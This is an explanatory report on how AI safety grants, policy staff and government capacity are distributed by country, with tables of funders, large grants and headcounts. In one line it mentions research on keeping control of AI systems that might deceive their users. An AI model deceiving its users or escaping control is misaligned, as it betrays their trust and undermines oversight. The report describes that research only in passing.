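# Where AI safety money, policy staff and government capacity are located

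## What is counted, and how a grant or a job is assigned to a country

AI safety is work intended to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Technical researchers test what AI models can do, study why they behave as they do, and look for ways to keep them under control. Policy analysts draft rules and advise governments. These people work in nonprofit research groups, universities, think tanks, government bodies and AI companies.

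Money for AI safety work comes from foundations, wealthy individuals, governments and AI companies. Foundations are the most visible. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders kept by the online grant platform Manifund, estimates that the largest foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made about $409 million in relevant grants in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for many of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. The US government pays university teams for safety research through a programme named AI Forge. AI companies employ their own safety staff and sometimes pay for outsiders' work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

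People who ask where AI safety work happens tend to be concerned about either power or the best use of donations. The concern about power is that companies and governments in a few rich countries take the main decisions about AI, and people everywhere live with the results. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) argues that the resulting rules and systems carry assumptions that fit other places poorly. When Tanzania's government wanted AI tools to help it budget for road repairs, the existing algorithms fell short because their developers had trained them on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. The paper also cites a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58% of which came from Europe and North America. Donors want to know whether the next million dollars would do more good in a place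 that has so far received very little.

Anyone counting AI safety work by country must first decide which work is AI safety and how to assign it to a country.

### Two senses of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two meanings of the term. In the broader sense, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. In the narrower sense, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.

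For a count of resources, AI safety can be defined roughly in two ways. The narrow sense covers technical research and policy work to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The broad sense also covers work on fairness, privacy, reliability and other harms of AI systems already in use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude some research even from the broad sense, such as research on how AI might help people flourish, because it does not aim to reduce harm.

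The paper favours the broad definition of AI safety and treats the line between social and catastrophic harms as arbitrary. It also notes that many researchers would probably accept the broad definition if asked, yet researchers in the field often regard work on bias or misinformation as marginal. This complicates counting organisations, because a group that says it works on AI safety may be using either definition.

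The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives some idea of how much the broad sense adds. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after screening. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors or odd cases in the data that make models go wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether an AI system would accept correction. A narrow count would probably drop most of the largest group and keep most of the smallest. The review is good evidence that the broad field is large. It can't reliably show that the narrow field is small, because the search closed in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where much narrow-sense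 work first appears.

A country's figure depends on which work is counted and whether organisations can be split. Suppose an organisation in Bogotá has ten staff. Eight check whether the chatbots that hospitals use to answer patients give worse advice in indigenous languages than in Spanish. The other two study whether the most capable AI models could help an attacker shut down a power grid. A broad count gives Colombia ten people. A narrow count gives it none if each organisation is included or excluded as a whole according to its main business, and two if the organisation is split.

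Splitting an organisation's funding and effort between AI safety and other causes is awkward in practice. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by an independent contractor who mapped the field in spring 2026 for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, gives the example of Non-Trivial. This programme for young researchers covers biosecurity, climate and global health as well as AI, and estimates put AI at 10–25% of its funding and effort. The contractor found it strange to say that the field includes a fifth of a scholarship programme, and expects such cases to become far more common.

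Funders also differ in what they count as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's current call for founders of new safety organisations automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, runs an "AI resilience" programme that covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological and cyber threats. The sum of the two budgets therefore fits neither definition exactly.

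Governments can also change what counts as AI safety work. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that other initiatives in his department were dealing with those. This moved the institute only part of the way towards the narrow sense, because in the same letter Kyle gave it a team on criminal misuse and listed fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, which are grave crimes but not usually called catastrophes.

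The choice of definition affects some countries' counts more than others. Anthony and colleagues argue that the main AI risks facing the Global South today have more to do with extraction and exclusion than with the systemic failures that worry safety researchers in the North. If organisations in the South work on the risks they see around them, a narrow definition will miss a larger share of them than of those in California.

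### Four ways to place a grant

A resource can reasonably be assigned to a country in at least four ways: by where the funder is based, where the recipient is legally registered, where the recipient's staff work, or which government the work is meant to influence.

Suppose a foundation in London gives $1 million to a charity registered in the US state of Delaware. The charity has eight employees: six in Nairobi, one in Washington and one working from home in Lisbon. They all advise Kenya's government on how to prepare for cyberattacks that use advanced AI.

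| What decides the country | Where the $1 million lands |
|---|---|
| Funder's seat | United Kingdom, $1,000,000 |
| Recipient's legal seat | United States, $1,000,000 |
| Where staff work | Kenya, $750,000; United States, $125,000; Portugal, $125,000 |
| Government the work aims to influence | Kenya, $1,000,000 |

All the rows are correct. The funder's seat shows who controls the money, and the legal seat shows which country's charity law applies to it. Staff location is the best guide to where expertise is building up. The government row matters most to someone worried about Kenya's readiness. It is also the hardest to fill in, because a group may advise several governments and much technical research is not aimed at any government.

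The staff row is also a simplification, because it divides the money equally among employees. If the employee in Washington earns three times as much as each of the others, and the whole grant is spent on salaries, the American share rises to $300,000 and the Kenyan share falls to $600,000. A table of jobs and a table of dollars can therefore show different national shares for the same eight people.

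Grants are often assigned to a country by the recipient's address, because funders already have it. 360Giving, a British charity that helps funders to publish grants data in a common format, reports that over two thirds of its publishers give some form of recipient location, while only one third give usable data on where the funded activity takes place. Its *Guide to location data* lets a funder enter the address of either a main office or a branch. In *Where do grants go?*, 360Giving describes a "headquarters effect", in which large sums seem to go to London because national charities have their head offices there. The Mott Foundation, an American funder, gives a similar warning about its *Interactive Map of Grants*, which shows where grantees are located. A grantee in Washington or London may be working anywhere in the world.

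Counting grants by where the recipient is registered can give a very different result from counting them by where the work is done. According to the Council on Foundations' *Advancing Locally Led Development*, which analysed grants for all causes from 2016 to 2019, US foundations sent 39% of their international grant money to recipients outside the United States, which leaves about 61% for recipients inside it. Only about 13% went to organisations that worked in the country where they were registered. These percentages should not be applied to AI safety, where the mix of funders and projects is different, but they show that legal seat cannot be assumed to match place of work.

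Astralis Foundation, an AI safety funder, is hard to assign to one country. It is a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation. Its team works remotely from the UK, the United States and Sweden, and it funds AI safety work in Europe and in Asia, including China. Even the funder's seat, which looks like the simplest of the four rules, could be either the UK or Sweden.

### Regranting, fiscal sponsorship and remote work

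Regranting means giving money to another body, which then chooses the final recipients. The same money can be counted twice as a result. In an example from 360Giving's *Following the money*, a funder gives £1 million to a second funder in some area, which then grants it to recipients there. If both funders publish their grants, the area appears to have received £2 million.

Counting both a grant to an intermediary and the onward grants it funds makes the total too high. The effect on geography depends on whether the onward grants are visible. If an intermediary in a big city doesn't publish where it sent the money, the count assigns all of it to that city and omits the final recipients. Intermediaries tend to be large organisations with offices in major cities, so regranting usually biases a count towards those cities.

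Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had given out $9.15 million in 1,276 small grants. A list that includes both funders' grants counts some of this money twice. An outsider cannot tell how much, because BlueDot has other donors and also spends money on its own courses. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, so anyone who assigns grants by the grantee's current address will place even the 2025 grant there.

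Manifund acknowledges that its table counts some money in more than one row, and expects this to make little difference overall. That is a reasonable assumption for a world total, but much less safe for a small country, where counting $2 million twice might double the figure.

Money from several funders at once is similarly hard to count. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Adding this total to the grants on those funders' own lists counts the money twice. The Alignment Project names its backers but doesn't publish how much each gave, so its £27 million cannot be divided among their countries.

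One way to avoid counting the same money twice is to leave out every grant whose recipient is a funder. 360Giving offered this as an option in its tracker of Covid-19 grants. It works if those intermediaries publish the grants they go on to make. If they don't, the money is left out altogether and the total is too low.

In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives money for a project that has no legal status of its own. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes how this works in the United States. The sponsor accepts and manages the funds and usually handles financial management and legal compliance, and the project can take tax-deductible donations without first setting up a tax-exempt body. A 2023 scan described in Magic Cabinet's *What the Heck is Fiscal Sponsorship, Anyway?* found over 12,000 projects under more than 600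 American sponsors.

When a sponsor and its project are in the same country, recording only the sponsor makes the count of organisations too low but leaves the national total correct. 360Giving's *Guide to regranting* mentions that funders sometimes use sponsors to reach organisations overseas. If the record of such a grant names only the sponsor, the grant is counted in the sponsor's country rather than the project's. Grants recorded this way for projects abroad with American sponsors make the United States total too high.

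Remote work distorts headcounts as well as grant totals. Counting every employee at head office overstates staff numbers in the countries where organisations register and understates them elsewhere. Counting people where they live corrects this but can overstate capacity in the countries where they live. For example, an employee who lives in Lisbon but works on Kenya would count as Portuguese capacity, although Portugal's government may not know of her work.

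Headcounts also contain errors unrelated to borders. The contractor who compiled a count for MATS Research repeatedly found the same people listed by several organisations, including one man who held senior positions at four. He was a central funder of many safety organisations and had often taken leadership or advisory roles in the groups he funded. Such repeats inflate the count wherever linked organisations cluster. Contractors, on the other hand, are undercounted because staff pages seldom list them, and the MATS contractor noted being left out of the count too. It is hard to say which countries' counts this omission lowers most.

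### Neglectedness and implicit prioritisation

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem or a place already receives. Donors consider it because extra resources usually achieve more where there are few already. For example, a ministry's first official who can interpret a safety test of an AI model makes more difference than its fiftieth.

Implicit prioritisation is a ranking of places that an observer infers from where resources went, not from what funders said. If a foundation spends nine tenths of its money in one country, the observer may conclude that it puts that country first. The foundation might reply that it had few applications from elsewhere, or that it chose the best researchers regardless of nationality. Any error in the location data also distorts the inference. If grants are mapped by the recipient's legal seat, the London foundation that paid for work in Nairobi appears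 to prefer the United States.

Grant records give exact sums, but only for grants that funders choose to publish, and they mostly locate a grant by the recipient's address. Headcounts better show where expertise is, and often use full-time equivalents, which count two half-time jobs as one. A government body's funder, legal seat and most of its staff are normally in the same country, so its location is seldom disputed. Publication counts locate papers by their authors' institutions and can easily end up including AI safety in the broad sense, while the membership of international expert panels reflects whom governments and organisers chose to invite. Accounts by people in a particular country can name local organisations that no foreign funder supports, but they rarely give a comparable total.

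## Grant records: who gives and where recipients are based

Manifund estimates how much thirteen AI safety funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. In the 1 November 2026 edition, the estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The estimates cover AI safety mostly in the narrow sense, and Manifund calls many of them best guesses.

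| Funder | Main seat | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | United States | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | United States | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | United Kingdom | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | United Kingdom and Sweden | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | United States | 35 | 64 |
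| Lightcone Commons | United States | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | not published | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | United States | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | United States since 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Germany | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | United States | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | United Kingdom and United States | 1 | 4 |

About 75% of the money expected in 2026 comes from funders based in the United States and 22% from funders based in Europe. The remaining 2% or so comes from two funds without a single clear base. No funder in the table is known to be based in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

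Several funders get their money from the same few people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also provided $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that recommends grants to donors. Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, provided the other $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing round and pledged $10 million to Lightcone Commons. A table by donor's nationality would therefore count tens of millions of dollars under Estonia instead of the United States.

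### How firm the totals are

Coefficient's 2025 figure is the sum of two public lists of grants on its website. The list for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund has 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the list for its GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks, has 43 worth $85.0 million. The lists change after the year ends. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

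Coefficient Giving also publishes its own totals, for a slightly different set of grants. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and building up organisations. The forecast for 2026 is more than $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

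In mid-October, the two public lists together showed $286.9 million for 2026, less than Coefficient had committed in one month. Manifund names three recent grants, totaling about $240 million, that are missing from the public database. A breakdown of the database by country in late 2026 would cover less than half of the year's money.

The other forecasts for 2026 are based on weaker evidence. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, wrote in its hiring materials that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but has since taken the page down. A few months earlier, the estimate had been $350 million. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare, so it will probably give less than that to AI safety. The GTR AI Safety Fund, in Berlin, has promised €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

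Manifund's $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is an extrapolation. The foundation announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. It is expected to be the second-largest AI safety funder in 2026, yet outsiders cannot assign any of that year's funding to a country. Its zero for 2025 depends on the definition of AI safety. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation gave $40.5 million in December 2025 to 208 community organisations, all in the United States. Some of that might count as AI safety under a very broad definition, which would raise the American share.

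The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time recommenders, whom it divides into tracks with separate budgets. It released its recommendations for the main round on 30 September 2026, and Manifund reports the revised total as $63.1 million across 115 grants, against an estimate of $14–28 million. The general track came to $13.5 million, within its estimate of $10–20 million, while the freedom track reached $31.2 million against an estimate of $2–4 million. Moskovitz's arrival as a second donor probably explains much of the growth, because Tallinn's part alone was close to the fund's total for 2025. Results from three smaller rounds, on climate, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, were not out by 1 November.

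The first round of Lightcone Commons also grew larger than planned. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), described a round of about $20 million in which paid evaluators make recommendations and donors keep full control of their money. By 1 November the platform expected about $45 million. It had expected to have recommendations by about 23 October, but had not published a total or a list of recipients. The only public result was an announcement by Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, that it would receive $275,000. The round therefore adds about $45 million to the estimate of giving, with almost no evidence yet of who will receive it.

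### How the Trace database is built

The largest collection of AI safety grant records is Trace, a free database that Manifund launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reported that the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion, in over 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Recorded funding had grown by a quarter and the number of grants by less than a tenth, so most of the added money probably came from a few very large grants or from new estimates.

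Manifund builds Trace in roughly four steps:

1. Automated programs copy records from funders' websites, older lists of donations, announcements by recipients, and Form 990, the annual tax return that American charities file. In late August 2026 Trace had 23 such sources in use and two more planned.
2. An AI system assigns most grants to a cause area. Manifund warns that these tags may be wrong.
3. Where a funder doesn't report its grants, Manifund enters its own best guess for the whole fund and marks it as an estimate.
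4. Readers can suggest corrections.

When an estimate of a funder's total giving doesn't list recipients, the money can be assigned to a country only by where the funder is based. This applies to most of the giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent grants. Trace puts the fund's giving since 2023 at $47 million but itemises only 9% of that, leaving about $43 million that went to organisations it doesn't identify.

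The choice of sources also favours the United States. Three of the 23 are American tax returns, and Trace has no tax filings from anywhere else. A small American charity's grant can enter the database even if nobody announced it, while a similar grant by an Indian or Brazilian charity would have to appear on a web page that Manifund copies. This probably makes the American share of recorded grants somewhat too high, though the effect on the total should be modest because most of the money comes from a few large funders.

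Manifund's description of Trace mentions tags for cause areas but not for countries. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that copies Coefficient's records, lists each grant's name, recipient, amount and date. Anyone who wants a breakdown by country has to look up the recipients one at a time, which is laborious, as two of Longterm Wiki's entries show.

Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* records funding for a single project, in which the researcher Owain Evans would test whether AI models know facts about themselves and their circumstances. Coefficient funded it through AI Safety Support (an Australian charity), Effective Ventures Foundation USA, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (in California). The whole entry is filed under AI Safety Support's name, so anyone locating grants by the name on the entry would assign this one to Australia, although two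 of the three recipients were American. The grant description doesn't include the location of the research.

The other entry, Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, describes a grant to a course that trains engineers for technical AI safety jobs. Coefficient awarded it £845,790 (about $1.04 million) and filed the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. A search of only the grants Coefficient files under AI would miss it, though the course is specifically about AI safety. The use of pounds suggests a British recipient but doesn't prove it.

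### Seven large grants, placed by country

Seven large AI grants that Coefficient made from 2019 to 2026 illustrate how a national share arises. Their recipients and amounts are public. They are not its seven largest, since Coefficient has made other grants of more than $20 million.

Five of the grants are recent. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, or how to get AI systems to act as people intend. Coefficient Giving also reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Another $10 million is helping the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. The fifth is the $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact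 in 2025.

The two older grants, of $55 million in 2019 and $39 million in 2021, went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Under a strict reading of the narrow definition, part of this money might not count, because the think tank also studies the ordinary military and economic uses of AI.

The next step is to give each recipient a country by its main office.

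| Recipient | Amount ($ million) | Country of main office |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | not stated |
| Redwood Research | 70 | United States |
| Epoch AI | 68 | United States |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 55 | United States |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 39 | United States |
| BlueDot Impact | 25.6 | United Kingdom when Coefficient made the grant |
| Tsimerman's institute | 10 | not stated |

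The seven grants total $427.6 million. Four of them, worth $232 million (54% of the money), went to American organisations. Organisations in the United Kingdom received 6%. The remaining 40% is not assigned to a country, and almost all of it is from one grant.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes the organisation's plans and hiring but doesn't give its office location. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, was previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, so Britain and the United States are both plausible. The table below gives the result for each location, then the result without the largest grants.

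| Grants included | US share of money | US share of grants | UK share of money | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 54% | 4 of 7 | 6% | 40% |
| All seven, Resolution in the United States | 92% | 5 of 7 | 6% | 2% |
| All seven, Resolution in the United Kingdom | 54% | 4 of 7 | 43% | 2% |
| Without Resolution | 87% | 4 of 6 | 10% | 4% |
| Without Resolution, Redwood and Epoch | 73% | 2 of 4 | 20% | 8% |

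The American share of the money is either 54% or 92%, depending on where Resolution, a new organisation, has its office. Without Resolution, the share is 87%. Without the three largest grants, it falls to 73%, but only four grants remain, so a single one could change the result by many percentage points.

The last step is to reassign recipients that belong to more than one country. Epoch's staff work in several countries. If, for illustration, half of its grant pays people outside the United States, the American share of the six grants excluding Resolution falls from 87% to 74%. If all of Epoch's money is instead counted in the United States, and BlueDot's grant is reassigned to San Francisco along with its headquarters, the share rises to 96%.

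Putting Resolution back in widens the range. The United States has 46% of the total if Resolution is counted in Britain and half of Epoch's money is counted abroad, and 100% if all seven recipients count as American. The American share of this sample is therefore large under every rule, but the exact percentage depends mostly on where three or four organisations are counted. None of the seven is known to be based outside North America and Britain.

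The totals also depend on how conditional and multi-year grants are counted. Resolution will receive $108 million for certain, and the other $52 million only if it hires well enough and needs enough computing power. Counting only the $108 million raises the American share from 54% to 62%, even though American organisations receive the same amount. Several grants run for two or three years, but a list by date of award counts the whole sum in the award year, so national shares jump whenever a large grant comes up for renewal.

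Manifund found that three grants in the sample, those to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, were missing from Coefficient's database. Someone who relied on that database alone would miss 56% of the money in the sample.

### Recipients in China, India, Africa and Latin America

Adding thirteen smaller awards to the seven large ones gives a somewhat wider sample. Seven of the thirteen are grants that Manifund named in 2026 as its best early ones. Three are the largest 2025 grants of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The others are the award to Manifold Markets and the two in Longterm Wiki. The twenty awards total about $435 million, an eighth of all the money in Trace.

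| Region | Awards to recipients based there | Total | Closest case in the funders' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | $0 | $38,000 to ChinaTalk, an American publication about China |
| India | 0 | $0 | none |
| Africa | 0 | $0 | a proposal from ILINA for a fellowship for African graduates, with no amount |
| Latin America | 0 | $0 | none |

These zeros are minimums. The sample favours large and successful grants, and recipients in these regions are more likely to appear among the thousands of small ones. A complete search of Trace might well find some, but it is unlikely to find enough to change the shares by money. BlueDot's 1,276 small grants total less than 6% of the single grant to Resolution, so even if all of them had gone to India, the American share of the money would barely change, though a count by number of grants would look very different.

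Searching grant titles for a country's name can give the wrong location for a recipient. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that ChinaTalk received $38,000 in 2023 and 2024, when it was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year. A search for "China" finds this grant, but the money went to an American writer who explains China to foreign readers. A grant to a Western group for talks with Chinese scientists would cause the same mistake.

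The African case is Cecil Abungu's proposal on Manifund for a junior research fellowship that combines a seminar with mentored research on AI and global catastrophic risk. Manifund publishes proposals before anyone has funded them. Most funders' records include only successful grants, so they omit African groups that applied and received nothing.

Some of the missing recipients may be in unpublished records, such as those of Astralis Foundation, whose remit covers Europe and Asia, including China. Manifund names three Astralis grantees, none of them Chinese: the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Geneva-based Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI. But Astralis had more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months, and its website doesn't give totals. It plans to move about $100 million in 2026. Even if all of that went to China, which is far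 from what Astralis describes, China would receive about 5% of the money Manifund expects from the thirteen funders.

Some countries receive no grants because eligibility rules exclude their applicants. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round as open to organisations worldwide "excluding adversarial nations". It doesn't name these nations, but they presumably include China. Mercor, an American company, has promised $5 million for safety research and accepts only applicants in the United States or the UK. AI Forge accepts only American universities. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for research in the UK.

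Other rules favour applicants near a funder's office without excluding anyone. The Foresight Institute, which funds work on AI and science, strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. It has added a smaller community site in Cape Town, so the preference might eventually help a few South African researchers. The GTR AI Safety Fund has no geographic focus, but its grantees since 2023 include two German organisations, the KIRA Center and Safe AI Germany, and the British organisation Apollo Research.

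The records also leave out most of the money that development agencies spend on AI in poorer countries, though much of that spending would count as AI safety only in the broad sense, if at all.

### What grant records leave out

Some grants never become public, and others appear late. BlueDot's website gives a total of 1,181 rapid grants, its smallest type, but its browsable list had only 851 entries. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, had published no grants by 1 November. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is about 123 grants and $4.9 million short of the fund's own total since 2017. These sums are small beside Coefficient's, but small funds are the most likely to support a first project in a country with no established organisation.

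Advised giving is harder to trace. Longview recommends grants to wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. If a donor takes the advice and pays the recipient directly, the payment may appear under the donor's name or not at all. Longview reported directing over $75 million across all causes in 2025, including more than $60 million for AI. For individual funds, it publishes only that its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in nine months, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the money went to any one country.

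The final recipients of regranted money can be traced in some cases but not others. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, many of them researchers, to spend on projects they choose. Thirteen of these regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund publishes its grants, so outsiders can see who received the money. Larger recipients are less open. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $94 million from Coefficient, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists it among FAR.AI's main supporters. Both organisations are American, so the only error in the national total is double counting. Resolution also has a small regranting budget, and its recipients could be in any country.

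Manifund presents regranting as a partial remedy for geographic concentration. It argues that grantmakers' personal networks, location and expertise limit whom they meet and which projects they notice. A person in Nairobi with $50,000 to give away would hear of projects that grantmakers in San Francisco wouldn't. The argument is plausible, but Manifund's list of successes doesn't test it, because the projects listed, such as Apollo Research and a dataset for measuring dangerous knowledge in AI models, were already close to the centre of the field.

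Networks matter more when funders don't take applications. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, as does Longview, apart from occasional open calls. Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered, Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety money. These five account for about 89% of the money expected in 2026. In most cases, a grantmaker would have to find an organisation in Lagos or São Paulo, and grant records don't show how widely the grantmakers looked.

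Data on rejected applications would help explain why a country has no recorded grants. If two Indian groups had applied to a fund and failed, the fund might only need to advertise in India. If two hundred had failed, the problem would be the selection process or the quality of the proposals, but the grant records would look the same. A few funders publish the number of applications they receive. Manifund's grantmaking.ai programme received 581 and funded 33, and a fund for research on AI systems that accept correction chose eight out of more than 100. Neither figure is broken down by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country had few applicants or an unusually low success rate.

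## Headcounts: where AI safety researchers and policy staff work

Grant records leave out AI safety staff whom companies, universities and governments pay from their own budgets. A headcount can include them, and can also show whether jobs are as concentrated in the United States as funding is.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is probably the most detailed headcount published so far. McAleese estimated that in September 2025 about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety research and about 500 on non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

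McAleese searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, then estimated their staff from their websites. Many policy organisations also do other work, so he guessed what fraction of their people worked on AI safety. The post gives no rules for what counts, but McAleese told a reader that the list covers organisations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That is close to the narrow sense, but the list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which mostly study AI systems already in use.

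The post's totals don't quite match its tables. The text gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs, but the table lists 45 with 489. The technical table gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, the figure in the text. Three of the technical groups closed in 2024, which leaves 604 FTEs at active ones. These differences don't change any country's share by more than two or three percentage points.

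The count also goes out of date quickly. McAleese estimates that technical staff grow by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. If both rates held for another year, the total would have been about 1,380 by September 2026. His tables predate the large grants of 2026, so they don't include Resolution, which is now hiring with its $160 million.

### Policy staff by country

McAleese doesn't sort his organisations by country, so the totals below are this report's own. They were calculated by assigning each of the 45 organisations in his non-technical table to the country of its main office and adding up the FTEs. The assignments are based on where each organisation is generally known to be based, not its legal registration.

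| Main office | Organisations | FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 180 | 37% | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20), Epoch AI (20) |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 146 | 30% | Centre for the Governance of AI (40), Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), AI Security Institute (25) |
| Rest of Europe | 4 | 79 | 16% | European AI Office (50), SaferAI (14) |
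| China | 4 | 35 | 7% | Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence (12) |
| Not placed | 6 | 49 | 10% | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
| India, Africa, Latin America | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |

Two of the six organisations without a country account for most of the group's FTEs. The Future Society has American and European arms. Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI, began in the Netherlands but has branches in many countries. The other four are small international bodies with 11 FTEs between them. Counting all six as American would raise the US share to 47%, while counting them all in continental Europe would raise its share to 26%, still behind the UK.

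The zeros mean only that McAleese found no organisations in those regions. Neither of his tables includes ILINA, which proposed the fellowship for African graduates on Manifund, or the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which has a grant from Astralis. A web search can easily miss small groups like these, especially those that publish in other languages or don't describe their work as AI safety.

Policy jobs seem much less concentrated in the United States than grants are. American organisations have 37% of the policy FTEs but received 54% to 92% of the money in the sample of seven large Coefficient grants. One reason is that the British government and the European Union pay for their own staff, who make up 75 of the 489 FTEs. Another is that the largest grants mostly went to technical research, which needs expensive engineers and computing power. The comparison is rough because a few big awards dominate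 the grant sample, while the headcount includes dozens of small organisations.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, accounts for 50 of the table's 79 FTEs in continental Europe. The other 29 are at independent organisations: 14 at SaferAI and 5 at CeSIA, both in Paris, and 10 at the Simon Institute in Geneva. China has more than these independent organisations, with 35, though some of its organisations have close links to the state.

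Epoch AI's 20 policy FTEs count as American here, although some of its staff work elsewhere. If all 20 were outside the United States, the American total would fall to 160, still above the UK's 146. Google DeepMind counts as British because its main office is in London, although its parent company is American.

### Technical researchers

The technical table is harder to sort by location because it contains about fifty small research groups, some with members in several countries. The fourteen groups with at least 15 FTEs are easier to locate, and they account for 347 FTEs, or 57% of the active total.

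Nine of the fourteen organisations are American, with 203 FTEs in total. They are Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29), MATS (20), Stanford University's Center for AI Safety (20), the Berkeley research centre Constellation (18), and OpenAI, FAR.AI and Transluce (15 each). Four are British, with 114 FTEs in total. They are the AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30), Apollo Research (19) and a university group led by David Krueger, which McAleese lists at Cambridge (15). Apart Research (30) works remotely.

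The large groups alone give the United States at least 34% of all technical FTEs and the UK at least 19%. The actual American share must be well above 34%, because many of the smaller groups are at American universities. The UK's share depends heavily on the AI Security Institute, as its three other large groups have 64 FTEs combined.

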